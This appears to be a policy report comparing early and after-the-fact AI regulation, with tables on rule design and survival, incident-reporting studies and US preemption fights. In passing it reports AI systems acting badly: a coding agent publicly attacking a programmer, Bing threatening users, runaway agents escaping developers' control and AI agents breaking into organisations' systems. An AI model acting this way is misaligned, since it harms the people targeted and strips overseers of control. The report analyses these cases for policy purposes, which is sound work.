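### Why a permit makes a quick response possible

Companies can usually sell a new AI product unless a law forbids it. Under a permit system, they need permission first, and the regulator can withdraw it. The process works roughly as follows:

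1. Legislators tell an agency to license the activity and set general aims.
2. The agency writes the conditions, and a company shows that it meets them.
3. The company reports crashes and other specified events while it operates.
4. After an incident, the agency suspends or narrows the permit. If the danger is urgent, the company can contest the order afterwards.
5. The company regains its permission by showing that it has fixed the problem.

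Nevada's 2012 regulation already let the state's DMV suspend a testing licence for up to 30 days before holding a hearing. California's rules are mixed in the same sense, because regulators wrote the suspension power in advance and used it after incidents.

California's DMV restricted Waymo six days after the Route 101 incident and suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash. Congress took 19 months to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act after the school deepfake cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair because an order against one company is much simpler than a national law. But the DMV could also act quickly because legislators had already decided who could stop the cars and on what grounds, which was the slowest part.

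A state can respond quickly to a crash without a permit system, as Arizona's governor did after the crash in Tempe. The larger benefit of permits may be that they let a regulator gather information and set requirements before a crash. Uber's move to Arizona shows that one state's permit conditions have limited effect if a neighbouring state has none.

Driver assistance largely falls outside this system. Tesla owners do not need a testing or deployment permit to use Autopilot, so regulators had no such permit to suspend as deaths accumulated. NHTSA had to investigate a possible defect and press for a recall. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention, more than seven years after a fatal crash in Florida led to the first federal investigation.

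### What the crash data shows

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance, Fortune reported in November. This is strong evidence that its cars injure people less often than human drivers do on the roads where it operates.

The comparison still depends on estimating how often human drivers would have crashed on similar streets. People do not report every minor crash to the police, so researchers have to adjust the human figures, and the result depends on how they do it. Waymo also chose where and when to operate, and most of its miles were on city streets. The average is therefore weaker evidence about safety on freeways, in snow or on rural roads, and it is no evidence about other companies' cars.

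Deaths are too rare for an equally firm conclusion. American drivers are involved, on average, in a little over one road death per 100 million miles, or about three in 270 million, so a difference of one or two deaths could easily be chance.

The federal reports are less useful for comparing companies. A company that drives more will report more crashes, and the Assembly committee paper's total of 927 reported crashes in 12 months includes crashes that other drivers caused. Some companies also reported driver assistance as self-driving, or the reverse, and NHTSA is still correcting those entries.

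Crash statistics also leave out the events that led to the freeway ban, because the cars in the construction zone didn't hit anything. A car can have an excellent injury record and still repeatedly make a mistake that could kill a road worker. California's 2026 rules partly fill this gap by requiring companies to report system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck.

It is harder to say how much of Waymo's record is due to regulation. The company has long operated in Phoenix, under much lighter state rules than California's, so its own caution and engineering may explain most of its record. A fairer test of permits would compare the same company's crash rates in strict and lenient states, adjusted for traffic and weather. The test would also need to include companies like Uber, whose weak safety practices a permit process might have caught.

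## Which kind is better designed, and which has lasted

Researchers can compare crash rates in strict and lenient states, but nobody counts the fake nudes, unfair rejections or catastrophes that an AI rule prevented. It is easier to compare how well lawmakers wrote the rules and what happened to those rules afterwards, even when the rules are very different.

The table covers 24 rules whose original start date had passed by 5 December 2026. It omits New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, Adam's Law and New York's second chatbot law, which have no track record yet. If lawmakers later tightened a rule, the change is listed in the original rule's row. The rules were well documented, not a random sample, so the counts that follow describe only these 24.

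| Rule | Class | First draft | Prompting event | Adopted | In force | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France, then EU: limit on automated decisions | Anticipatory | Mid-1970s | Plan to link state files | 1978; EU 1995 | 1978; GDPR 2018 | In force; court widened it in 2023 |
| Illinois: biometric privacy | Anticipatory | 2008 | Bankruptcy of a fingerprint company (near miss) | October 2008 | October 2008 | In force; damages limited in 2024 |
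| Nevada: self-driving tests | Anticipatory | 2011 | None | June 2011 | 2012 | Loosened in 2017 and 2019 |
| California: self-driving permits | Mixed | 2013 | None at first; later the Cruise crash and other incidents | 2014 | 2014 | Strengthened in 2026 |
| San Francisco: face recognition ban | Anticipatory | 2019 | None in the city | May 2019 | 2019 | In force; some officers got around it |
| Texas: election deepfakes | Anticipatory | 2019 | None | 2019 | 2019 | In force |
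| New York City: hiring audits | Unsettled | Early 2020 | Unclear | Late 2021 | July 2023 | In force; weakly enforced |
| South Korea: sexual deepfakes | Reactive | By early 2020 | Women targeted with deepfakes | 2020 | June 2020 | Strengthened in 2024 |
| US: crash reporting order | Reactive | None published | Crashes since 2016 | June 2021 | June 2021 | Narrowed in 2023 and 2025 |
| China: recommendation algorithms | Mostly reactive | August 2021 | Price discrimination; delivery riders' injuries | December 2021 | March 2022 | In force |
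| China: deep synthesis | Mostly reactive | January 2022 | Fraud and defamation | November 2022 | January 2023 | Strengthened in 2025 |
| China: generative AI | Mostly anticipatory | April 2023 | New chatbots | July 2023 | August 2023 | In force |
| US: Executive Order 14110, reports on large models | Anticipatory | 2023 | None | October 2023 | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU: ban on manipulative systems | Anticipatory | April 2021 | None | June 2024 | February 2025 | In force |
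| EU: systemic-risk duties | Anticipatory | 2023 | Release of ChatGPT | June 2024 | August 2025 | In force |
| EU: stand-alone high-risk systems | Varies by use | April 2021 | Varies by use | June 2024 | Not yet | Delayed to December 2027 |
| Colorado: AI Act | Unsettled | 2024 | Research on discrimination | May 2024 | Never | Repealed and replaced in May 2026 |
| California AB 2839: election deepfakes | Varies by clause | Early 2024 | New Hampshire robocall, plus forecasts | September 2024 | September 2024 | Struck down in 2025 |
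| South Korea: safety of the largest models | Anticipatory | By 2024 | None | December 2024 | January 2026 | Mostly unenforced |
| US: TAKE IT DOWN Act | Reactive | June 2024 | School deepfake cases | May 2025 | May 2025; removal duty May 2026 | In force |
| California: SB 53 | Anticipatory | January 2025 | None | September 2025 | January 2026 | In force |
| California: SB 243, companion chatbots | Reactive | January 2025 | Sewell Setzer's death | October 2025 | January 2026 | Strengthened by Adam's Law |
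| Minnesota: nudification ban | Reactive | 2025 | Fake nudes made from Facebook photos | May 2026 | August 2026 | On hold since October 2026 |
| EU: ban on sexual deepfake systems | Reactive | Spring 2026 | Grok images | June 2026 | 2 December 2026 | In force |

Eleven rules are wholly or mostly anticipatory, and eight are wholly or mostly reactive. One is mixed. The other four are either unsettled or combine clauses with different origins.

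### Five criteria for design

A well-designed rule should do five things:

- name the conduct, so that a company does not decide for itself what it must do;
- let an outsider check compliance from records, tests or the product's output;
- warn someone outside the company of a danger before anyone is hurt;
- cover the next variant of the harm as well as the one its drafters had in mind;
- give an enforcer, or the victims, powers that a company would take seriously.

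The scores below apply to each rule as lawmakers first adopted it, since later fixes are weak evidence of how well it was originally drafted. Each score is a yes-or-no judgement, and another reader would change some of them.

| Criterion | Anticipatory rules that meet it | Anticipatory rules that fall short | Reactive rules that meet it | Reactive rules that fall short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
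| Names the conduct | 6 of 11 | EU manipulation ban, EU systemic-risk duties, Chinese generative AI rules, Korean safety duties, SB 53 | 7 of 8 | Chinese recommendation rules |
| Compliance can be checked | 6 of 11 | Limit on automated decisions, San Francisco, Texas, EU manipulation ban, SB 53 | 6 of 8 | Korean deepfake offence, EU deepfake ban |
| Warns before harm | 6 of 11 | Limit on automated decisions, Illinois, San Francisco, Texas, EU manipulation ban | 3 of 8 | Korean deepfake offence, TAKE IT DOWN Act, SB 243, Minnesota, EU deepfake ban |
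| Covers the next variant | 6 of 11 | Limit on automated decisions, Nevada, Texas, EU systemic-risk duties, SB 53 | 5 of 8 | Korean deepfake offence, Chinese recommendation rules, TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| Has an enforcer with powers | 9 of 11 | Executive Order 14110, Korean safety duties | 8 of 8 | None |

Rules written after incidents more often specify the conduct they forbid, probably because an incident shows drafters what to prohibit. Rules written before harms occurred more often provide early warning, through permits, registration or reports on a model's abilities. The American crash reporting order does both, because it specifies which crashes must be reported and includes many in which nobody was hurt.

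The scores do not show that laws written after an incident are narrower than laws written early. Five of the eight reactive rules cover the next variant, compared with six of the eleven anticipatory ones. Early drafters also had a particular harm in mind, and sometimes it was the wrong one. For example, drafters in Texas expected a fake video, but the first notorious case was a phone call.

The comparison favours reactive rules somewhat unfairly. Five of the eight deal with fake images or recordings, which an investigator can look at. It is much harder to check whether a developer has properly assessed the risk of a biological attack, regardless of when the law was written.

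California's permits for self-driving cars, the only mixed rule, meet all five criteria. But the Cruise case showed how much their enforcement depended on a company's honesty.

### Ten incidents and one escalation procedure

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether reporting criteria cover the incidents they are meant to cover. They built their own procedure from rules in health, finance, cybersecurity and other fields, tried it on ten incidents, and used the difficulties they met to examine the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. They did not apply those laws' definitions directly to the incidents.

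An assessor first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the subject, such as military use, is excluded. Three kinds of event then go straight to the top level even if nobody has been hurt: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control. For anything else, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and judges them together. The assessor also considers the type and severity of the harm, whether it crosses borders, whether it can be reversed, and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness that others share. The result is "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information) or "discard".

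| Incident | Result |
| --- | --- |
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Grok users make sexual deepfakes on a large scale | Escalate |
| Exposed database on Moltbook, an AI agent platform | Alert |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate |
| Coding agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot in India, AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
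| Israeli military's use of AI to select targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian influence campaigns | Escalate |
| Russian network plants propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

The procedure worked well for sudden, serious events with a clear link to AI, such as the espionage. It worked poorly for harm that accumulates. Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak, but no single image would have counted as a severe incident. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but there is no one event to report.

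Gomez and colleagues trace such gaps to four weaknesses in current rules. The AI Act and SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed, even when a developer can see the danger but not its consequences. For example, a company may know that a thief has copied its model but never learn what the thief did with it. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

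Both laws also assess incidents one at a time, whereas EU law on financial firms' computer systems makes firms combine failures that share a cause.

The thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53 are hard to use for different reasons. To apply the AI Act, a developer has to work out which EU duties protect fundamental rights and what would violate each of them. SB 53's numbers are precise, but so high that a breach affecting 10,000 people could fall below them. The financial rules use lower figures, such as 100,000 affected clients or a loss above €100,000.

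The last weakness is that both laws are written for events with a beginning and an end. For continuous harm, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track fraud against a normal level and issue an alert when losses exceed it. A chatbot company would report an abnormal rise in users at risk. That would require common definitions and years of data, most of which the companies hold.

Ten hand-picked incidents cannot show how often a rule fails, and the study gives no verdict under the AI Act or SB 53 for each one. The scoring also involved judgement. The Grok and chatbot cases reached level 3 of 5 in several categories of harm but never level 4, the threshold for escalation. They escalated only because the researchers considered the combined harm severe. The researchers also misstate SB 53 in one place, writing that property damage is enough to make a theft of model weights reportable.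 The signed law requires death or injury, so their criticism of it is, if anything, too mild.

### 480 incidents and nine provisions

Mumtaz and colleagues examined far more incidents in much less depth. They began with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and removed deliberate misuse, scams, copyright disputes and other cases of limited relevance, which left 480. They then searched the reports for evidence that companies had followed nine provisions. Two came from the AI Act, two from the GDPR and five from a voluntary risk-management framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

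| Measure | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring after release (AI Act) | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| Reporting of serious incidents (AI Act) | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents to which it was relevant |
| Continuous monitoring (NIST) | Evidence in 9.4% |
| Recall, suspension or withdrawal (NIST) | Evidence in 57.5% |
| GDPR, 219 relevant incidents | 3.7% compliant, 4.1% non-compliant, 92.2% unclear |
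| Non-compliant under at least two of the three regimes | 47 incidents, or 9.8% |

Companies often withdrew a system after public criticism, but the reports seldom mention anyone monitoring it beforehand. Of the 24 incidents that internal monitoring had detected, 87.5% at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring provision, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders had found.

That gap is less impressive than it looks. The coding rule for monitoring counted how a problem was detected as part of the evidence, so an incident that internal monitoring had caught was almost certain to score well. The database also misses problems that companies fixed quietly, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge.

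The term "non-compliance" is also misleading. The AI Act's monitoring and incident-reporting duties for high-risk systems had not begun to apply, and many of the incidents happened outside Europe. NIST's framework is voluntary, so a company cannot violate it. A news story may omit a safeguard that existed. The study reports that 99.6% of incidents lacked evidence of a data protection impact assessment, but its list of coding rules does not include that provision.

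Duties to monitor and report leave almost no public trace, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies carry them out. The study does not separate provisions written before harms occurred from those written after incidents, so it cannot show which kind does better.

### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industries important to national defence. Developers had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

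In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but never completed it. Donald Trump, who had campaigned on repealing the order, revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued.

One related institution, the AI Safety Institute, survived. The department had announced it within days of the order, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A draft federal law from June 2026 would give the centre a basis in statute, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

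### Attempts to override state laws

After removing the main federal rule, Republicans tried to stop states from writing their own by putting a moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium in July 2025. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that supporters were circulating new language by November.

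On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this order's effect depends on lawsuits and on how much states want the money.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces other steps taken in 2026. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that a federal regulatory scheme preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, and by then Colorado had replaced its act.

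Congress can override state law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have led the attempt to write a bill, and they released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that she came to support it because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The draft is anticipatory because she was responding to a capability rather than a recorded harm.

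Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would require large developers to publish safety frameworks much like those SB 53 requires. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate their use. According to a document from Trahan's office, the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one.

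The sponsors moved the frontier-model part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). They introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models. The bill's requirements include independent audits and incident reporting, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

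The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave alone state rules that protect minors and rules for those who use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast. Such preemption would therefore mainly affect state laws written before harms occurred and spare most of those written after incidents.

On 19 November, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. SB 53 and its copies would probably survive only where they are stricter than the federal law, so the outcome would depend on who decides which is stricter.

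LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees and no vote. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless the House and Senate pass it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, having won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump will still be able to veto bills.

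### Counting what became of the rules

Each of the 24 rules has one of seven outcomes. A rule is kept if it applies with its substance unchanged, and strengthened if lawmakers, regulators or courts have extended it. It is delayed if its start date has been pushed back and it does not yet apply. It is narrowed if it now covers less or carries lighter consequences, though correcting an obvious error does not count as narrowing. A rule can also be struck down by a court or repealed by a government. It is unenforced if officials have announced that they will hold back on enforcement, a court has suspended it, or an audit has found that the authority barely applies it. Where several outcomes fit, the table includes only the one that leaves the rule weakest.

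| Outcome | Anticipatory | Reactive | Mixed | Unsettled or varied | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Strengthened | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Delayed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrowed | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Struck down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Repealed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Unenforced | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 24 |

Seven of the eleven anticipatory rules are intact, meaning kept or strengthened, as are six of the eight reactive ones. If one fewer reactive rule were intact, the two shares would be almost equal.

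The four unsettled or varied rules matter more because none of them is still intact. If all four counted as anticipatory, seven of fifteen anticipatory rules would be intact, against six of eight reactive ones. If all four counted as reactive, anticipatory rules would be ahead, with seven of eleven intact against six of twelve reactive ones. Any claim that one kind lasts longer therefore depends heavily on how one classifies Colorado's AI Act and a few similar laws.

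The clearest difference is that lawmakers or regulators tightened three of the eight reactive rules but none of the anticipatory ones. The limit on automated decisions expanded only because a court interpreted it more broadly. Legislators in South Korea and California acted again after more victims had come to public attention, and China's regulator cited continuing misuse. There have been no victims to prompt legislators to strengthen the catastrophe laws, and the Hugging Face breach had not led to changes in SB 53 by early December.

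No government has repealed any of the eight reactive rules. That fits Romano's complaint that crisis laws are hard to remove, but half of the eight have applied for less than two years.

### Other explanations for the pattern

A rule's age makes little difference overall to whether it is intact. Eight of the 13 rules that first applied before 2024 are intact, as are six of the 11 with later start dates. Among the later rules, three of the four anticipatory ones and three of the four reactive ones are intact. Being intact means little for the newest rules, such as the EU's ban on sexual deepfake systems, which had applied for only three days at the time of this count.

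The rules that are still intact differ from the rest more in breadth than in timing. Five rules place duties on ordinary organisations in many industries, such as banks and employers: the limit on automated decisions, the Illinois biometric law, New York City's hiring law, the EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's act. Of these five, only the limit on automated decisions is intact, compared with 13 of the other 19 rules. Three of the four rules in the unsettled or varied class are broad, which may be why that class did so badly.

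Broad rules also impose costs on more companies, so the effects of breadth and cost are hard to separate. Ten rules have been weakened, delayed or repealed, and relief for companies was a stated or evident reason in seven cases. Four of the seven are anticipatory (Illinois, Nevada, South Korea's safety duties and Executive Order 14110), one is reactive (the crash reporting order), and two are unsettled or varied (Colorado and the EU's high-risk duties). Nobody has published comparable cost figures for all of them, so we can't check whether the most expensive rules fared worst.

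American constitutional law is the most likely explanation for the two court defeats. Judges struck down California's AB 2839 and suspended Minnesota's nudification ban, both of which restrict what people may create or publish. Neither law was written purely in anticipation of harm. Courts have not struck down or suspended the Chinese, South Korean or EU rules on fake media.

A change of party explains the end of Executive Order 14110 better than anything about its design. It was easy to revoke because a president can end an executive order with a signature, while repealing a statute takes a vote in Congress. Party control does not explain why Colorado replaced its act, because Democrats held the governorship and both chambers when they passed it and when they replaced it. The role of party is less clear for the crash reporting order, which the Biden administration relaxed in 2023 and the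 Trump administration relaxed further in 2025.

None of these counts include bills that never became law. SB 1047 is the best-known anticipatory example. Another is a Republican's frontier AI bill that died in Utah's Senate in 2026 after the Trump administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Reactive bills fail too. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, on chatbots and minors, and the House never took up the DEFIANCE Act after the Senate passed it in 2024. Counting these four bills as failures would leave seven of 13 anticipatory measures and six of ten reactive ones intact.

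Nobody has a full list of failed bills, so those fractions could be much higher or lower. The missing bills also affect the design scores, because legislators in California and New York gave up the strictest provisions of their frontier laws before the laws were final. SB 53 may have lasted so far partly because its opponents had already removed most of what they would have fought.

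## What the record implies for risks that have not yet appeared

Legislators who worry about a harm that nobody has recorded have no past cases to guide them. Their advisers disagree about whether to wait for evidence, pass rules that produce it, or prepare society to cope with whatever happens.

### The case for waiting

The day after Newsom signed SB 53, legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier argued for patience in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025). They argue that legislators who act quickly usually get the details wrong, and that the mistakes last because companies and their advisers adapt to a statute and then resist changing it. A large state's mistakes can also spread beyond its borders. California's flammability rule for furniture in effect became a national standard, and manufacturers across the country used potentially toxic flame retardants to meet it.

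Dickinson and Frazier would leave most AI harms to the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. Even without a statute on AI, a court can consider whether a company was negligent or sold a defective product.

The record shows that early drafters got details wrong, as Texas did with its video-only deepfake law and California with its reporting duty, but the mistakes that burdened companies seldom lasted. China's regulator soon dropped its impossible accuracy rule, Colorado replaced its AI Act before it applied, and Illinois limited the damages its law allowed. Most of the lasting mistakes, such as the EU's narrow definition of a "serious incident", favoured companies.

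The courts' record is mixed too. Dickinson and Frazier expect litigation to reveal facts that no legislator could have anticipated, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI produced new allegations about how often the company had lost control of its agents. But the Setzer case settled before any court decided what had caused the boy's death. Damages also help little if the harm far exceeds the company's assets. Dickinson and Frazier accept narrow, temporary statutes for truly new and systemic risks, so they are closer to the supporters of early rules than they first appear.

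The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses Newsom's own demand for evidence to criticize him. About 18 months after he vetoed SB 1047, he ordered state agencies to develop certifications for companies that want to sell AI to the state. Those companies would have to describe their policies on matters such as "harmful bias" and "human autonomy", which the order did not define. The complaint about vagueness is fair, but it has little bearing on when to write rules, because cases of biased software had been documented for years by 2026.

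Newsom's veto is also the closest thing to a test of waiting for harm before regulating. By November 2026, AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for much stricter rules. Under these, the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing at every stage of a model's development and use, and widen incident reporting. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

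Some of this resembles the bill he had vetoed. Waiting gave him much better evidence, but it also meant two years without those powers and some modest damage. That tradeoff looks reasonable in hindsight, though nobody knew in 2024 that the victim of the first serious incident would be able to repair the damage.

### The case for rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that waits for evidence may be relying on people who have good reasons to withhold it. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A disaster without precedent also leaves no data until it happens. For example, the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful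 missions before it broke apart in 1986.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Knowing little about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce information about the risk. They list 15 evidence-seeking measures. By February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one of them, a government institute for AI safety.

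*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way to avoid acting either too early or too late. Developers choose their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government checks their claims. The approach comes from the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues.

So far the law has produced little public evidence. Most of what people learned about runaway agents in 2026 came from companies' announcements, journalists and one of the victims. A process rule yields evidence only if fairly ordinary failures trigger it. The federal crash reporting order is a better model because it covers many crashes in which nobody was hurt. Even under its original version, the paperwork took the equivalent of about 16 full-time employees across the whole industry.

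Casper and colleagues call the cost of accidentally making too many developers register "practically negligible", which is plausible if registering takes only a short form. But the EU's high-risk duties are also largely process rules, as were the impact assessments in Colorado's first act. Legislators delayed the EU duties and repealed the Colorado assessments, partly to relieve companies. The amount of work a rule demands, and the number of organisations that must do it, seem to matter more than whether the rule counts as process or substance.

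Casper and colleagues are also suspicious of some of the people who ask for more evidence. Five of the 17 authors of a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article should have listed but did not. However, Alondra Nelson, another of its authors, was one of four experts who advised California on its November 2026 recommendations. At least in her case, asking for evidence was compatible with supporting strict rules later.

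### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative but think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. They want governments to rely on many defences and call resilience the most neglected of them.

Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes resilience as the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, distributed repairs faster and built safer browsers. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Against biological attacks, governments could improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These defences work whether or not an attacker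 used AI, which is useful when nobody can predict how an attack will happen.

They accept that precaution is sometimes justified but want strong justification before products are restricted because of predicted harm. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The United States also restricted exports of encryption software but later eased those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They add that limits on releasing AI models gain only a few months, because competitors and freely available models soon catch up.

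The Hugging Face breach supports part of their case. The company detected and disclosed the attack before it knew whose models were responsible, so its defences did not depend on any AI rule. But the argument about release mostly concerns misuse, and nobody had misused the unreleased prototype. Only OpenAI could have kept the agents contained.

Resilience also helps less when the first injury is already serious. For example, a platform can find copies of an abusive image only after somebody has made it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments neglect resilience because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Like Casper and colleagues, they support transparency and audits, so the two groups agree on much of what governments should do first.

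### A decision rule with invented numbers

A simple rule makes these disagreements easier to compare. A government should act early if

*p* × *A* > *C* + *W*

where *p* is the probability that the harm happens without the rule, *A* is the loss the rule would avoid if it did, *C* is the cost of complying with the rule and enforcing it, and *W* is the expected cost of getting the rule wrong.

The numbers in this example are invented. A harm has a 2% chance of happening within five years and would cost $100 billion. A rule would prevent 30% of that loss, or $30 billion, so its expected benefit is $600 million. Compliance and enforcement would cost $200 million. The drafters have a 50% chance of targeting the rule badly, which would cost a further $600 million, so *W*, the expected cost of bad targeting, is $300 million. The expected benefit exceeds the total expected cost of $500 million, so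 the government should adopt the rule unless the probability of the harm falls below about 1.7%.

This assumes that the government must adopt the rule now or never. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous and an 80% chance that it is harmless. If it is dangerous, the harm has a 10% chance of happening over the five years, so the overall probability is still 2%. After a year, evidence may show which is true. If the government waits for that evidence, people go unprotected during the first year, which carries a fifth of the risk. For simplicity, assume the rule costs $500 million whenever the government adopts it, or $100 million if the government adopts it now and repeals it after a year.

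| Strategy | Net benefit if the rule avoids $30 billion | Net benefit if it avoids $300 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt the rule now and keep it | $100 million | $5.50 billion |
| Wait a year, then adopt it only if the danger is real | $380 million | $4.70 billion |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then decide | $0 (not worth adopting) | $4.30 billion |
| Require reports for a year at a cost of $50 million, then adopt the rule only if the danger is real | $330 million | $4.65 billion |
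| Adopt the rule now and repeal it after a year if there is no danger | $420 million | $5.82 billion |

With the smaller loss, waiting is better than a permanent rule, even though the permanent rule passed the simple test. By waiting, the government gets an 80% chance of saving $500 million, worth $400 million on average, and gives up only $120 million of expected protection. This advantage depends on new information arriving, and Casper and colleagues fear that it won't. In that case, a cheap reporting rule recovers most of the advantage.

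The larger loss represents harm that nobody can undo. After a recoverable harm, a government can legislate to prevent the next case, so the first may be a small part of the total, but an irreversible harm may leave no later cases to prevent. In this example, a permanent rule is better than waiting if it would avoid more than $100 billion in losses. Requiring only reports is then a poor substitute, because reports do not prevent any harm in the first year.

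A rule that the government can drop is the best option in both columns, but only if the evidence arrives and the government actually drops the rule.

Nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe without precedent, and in a book that Casper and colleagues quote, Narayanan and Kapoor call attempts to estimate it meaningless because there are no past data. But a legislator needs to judge only whether the probability is above or below the break-even point, which is easier than naming a figure. A more serious problem is that a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any rule. One partial safeguard is to count only the loss that the rule would prevent and cheaper measures, including resilience, would not.

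### Hoping for a warning shot

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe hope that a smaller disaster, which they call a "warning shot", will come first and frighten governments into acting. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, considers this hope callous and mistaken. She founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI.

Elmore imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while lawyers offer explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. She argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. Campaigners therefore have to persuade people beforehand, just as they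 would if no disaster were coming.

A commenter added an argument by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A warning shot by definition does little damage, so anyone who doubts the danger can cite that as proof that there is none. Other replies to Elmore were less pessimistic. One recommended keeping policy proposals ready for moments when officials are unusually attentive, which Elmore thought compatible with her view. Another argued that accidents matter more for what engineers learn from them, as in aviation, than for the political will they create. That argument supports investigating accidents but gives little reason to count on them.

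History gives Elmore some support. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 led to two international conventions within five months, but the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to none. Past cases suggest that a disaster is more likely to produce a treaty if five conditions hold:

- an institution with technical expertise already exists, and rival governments trust it enough to negotiate there;
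- the cause is clear;
- the harm crosses borders;
- governments' interests are reasonably aligned;
- a workable solution is available.

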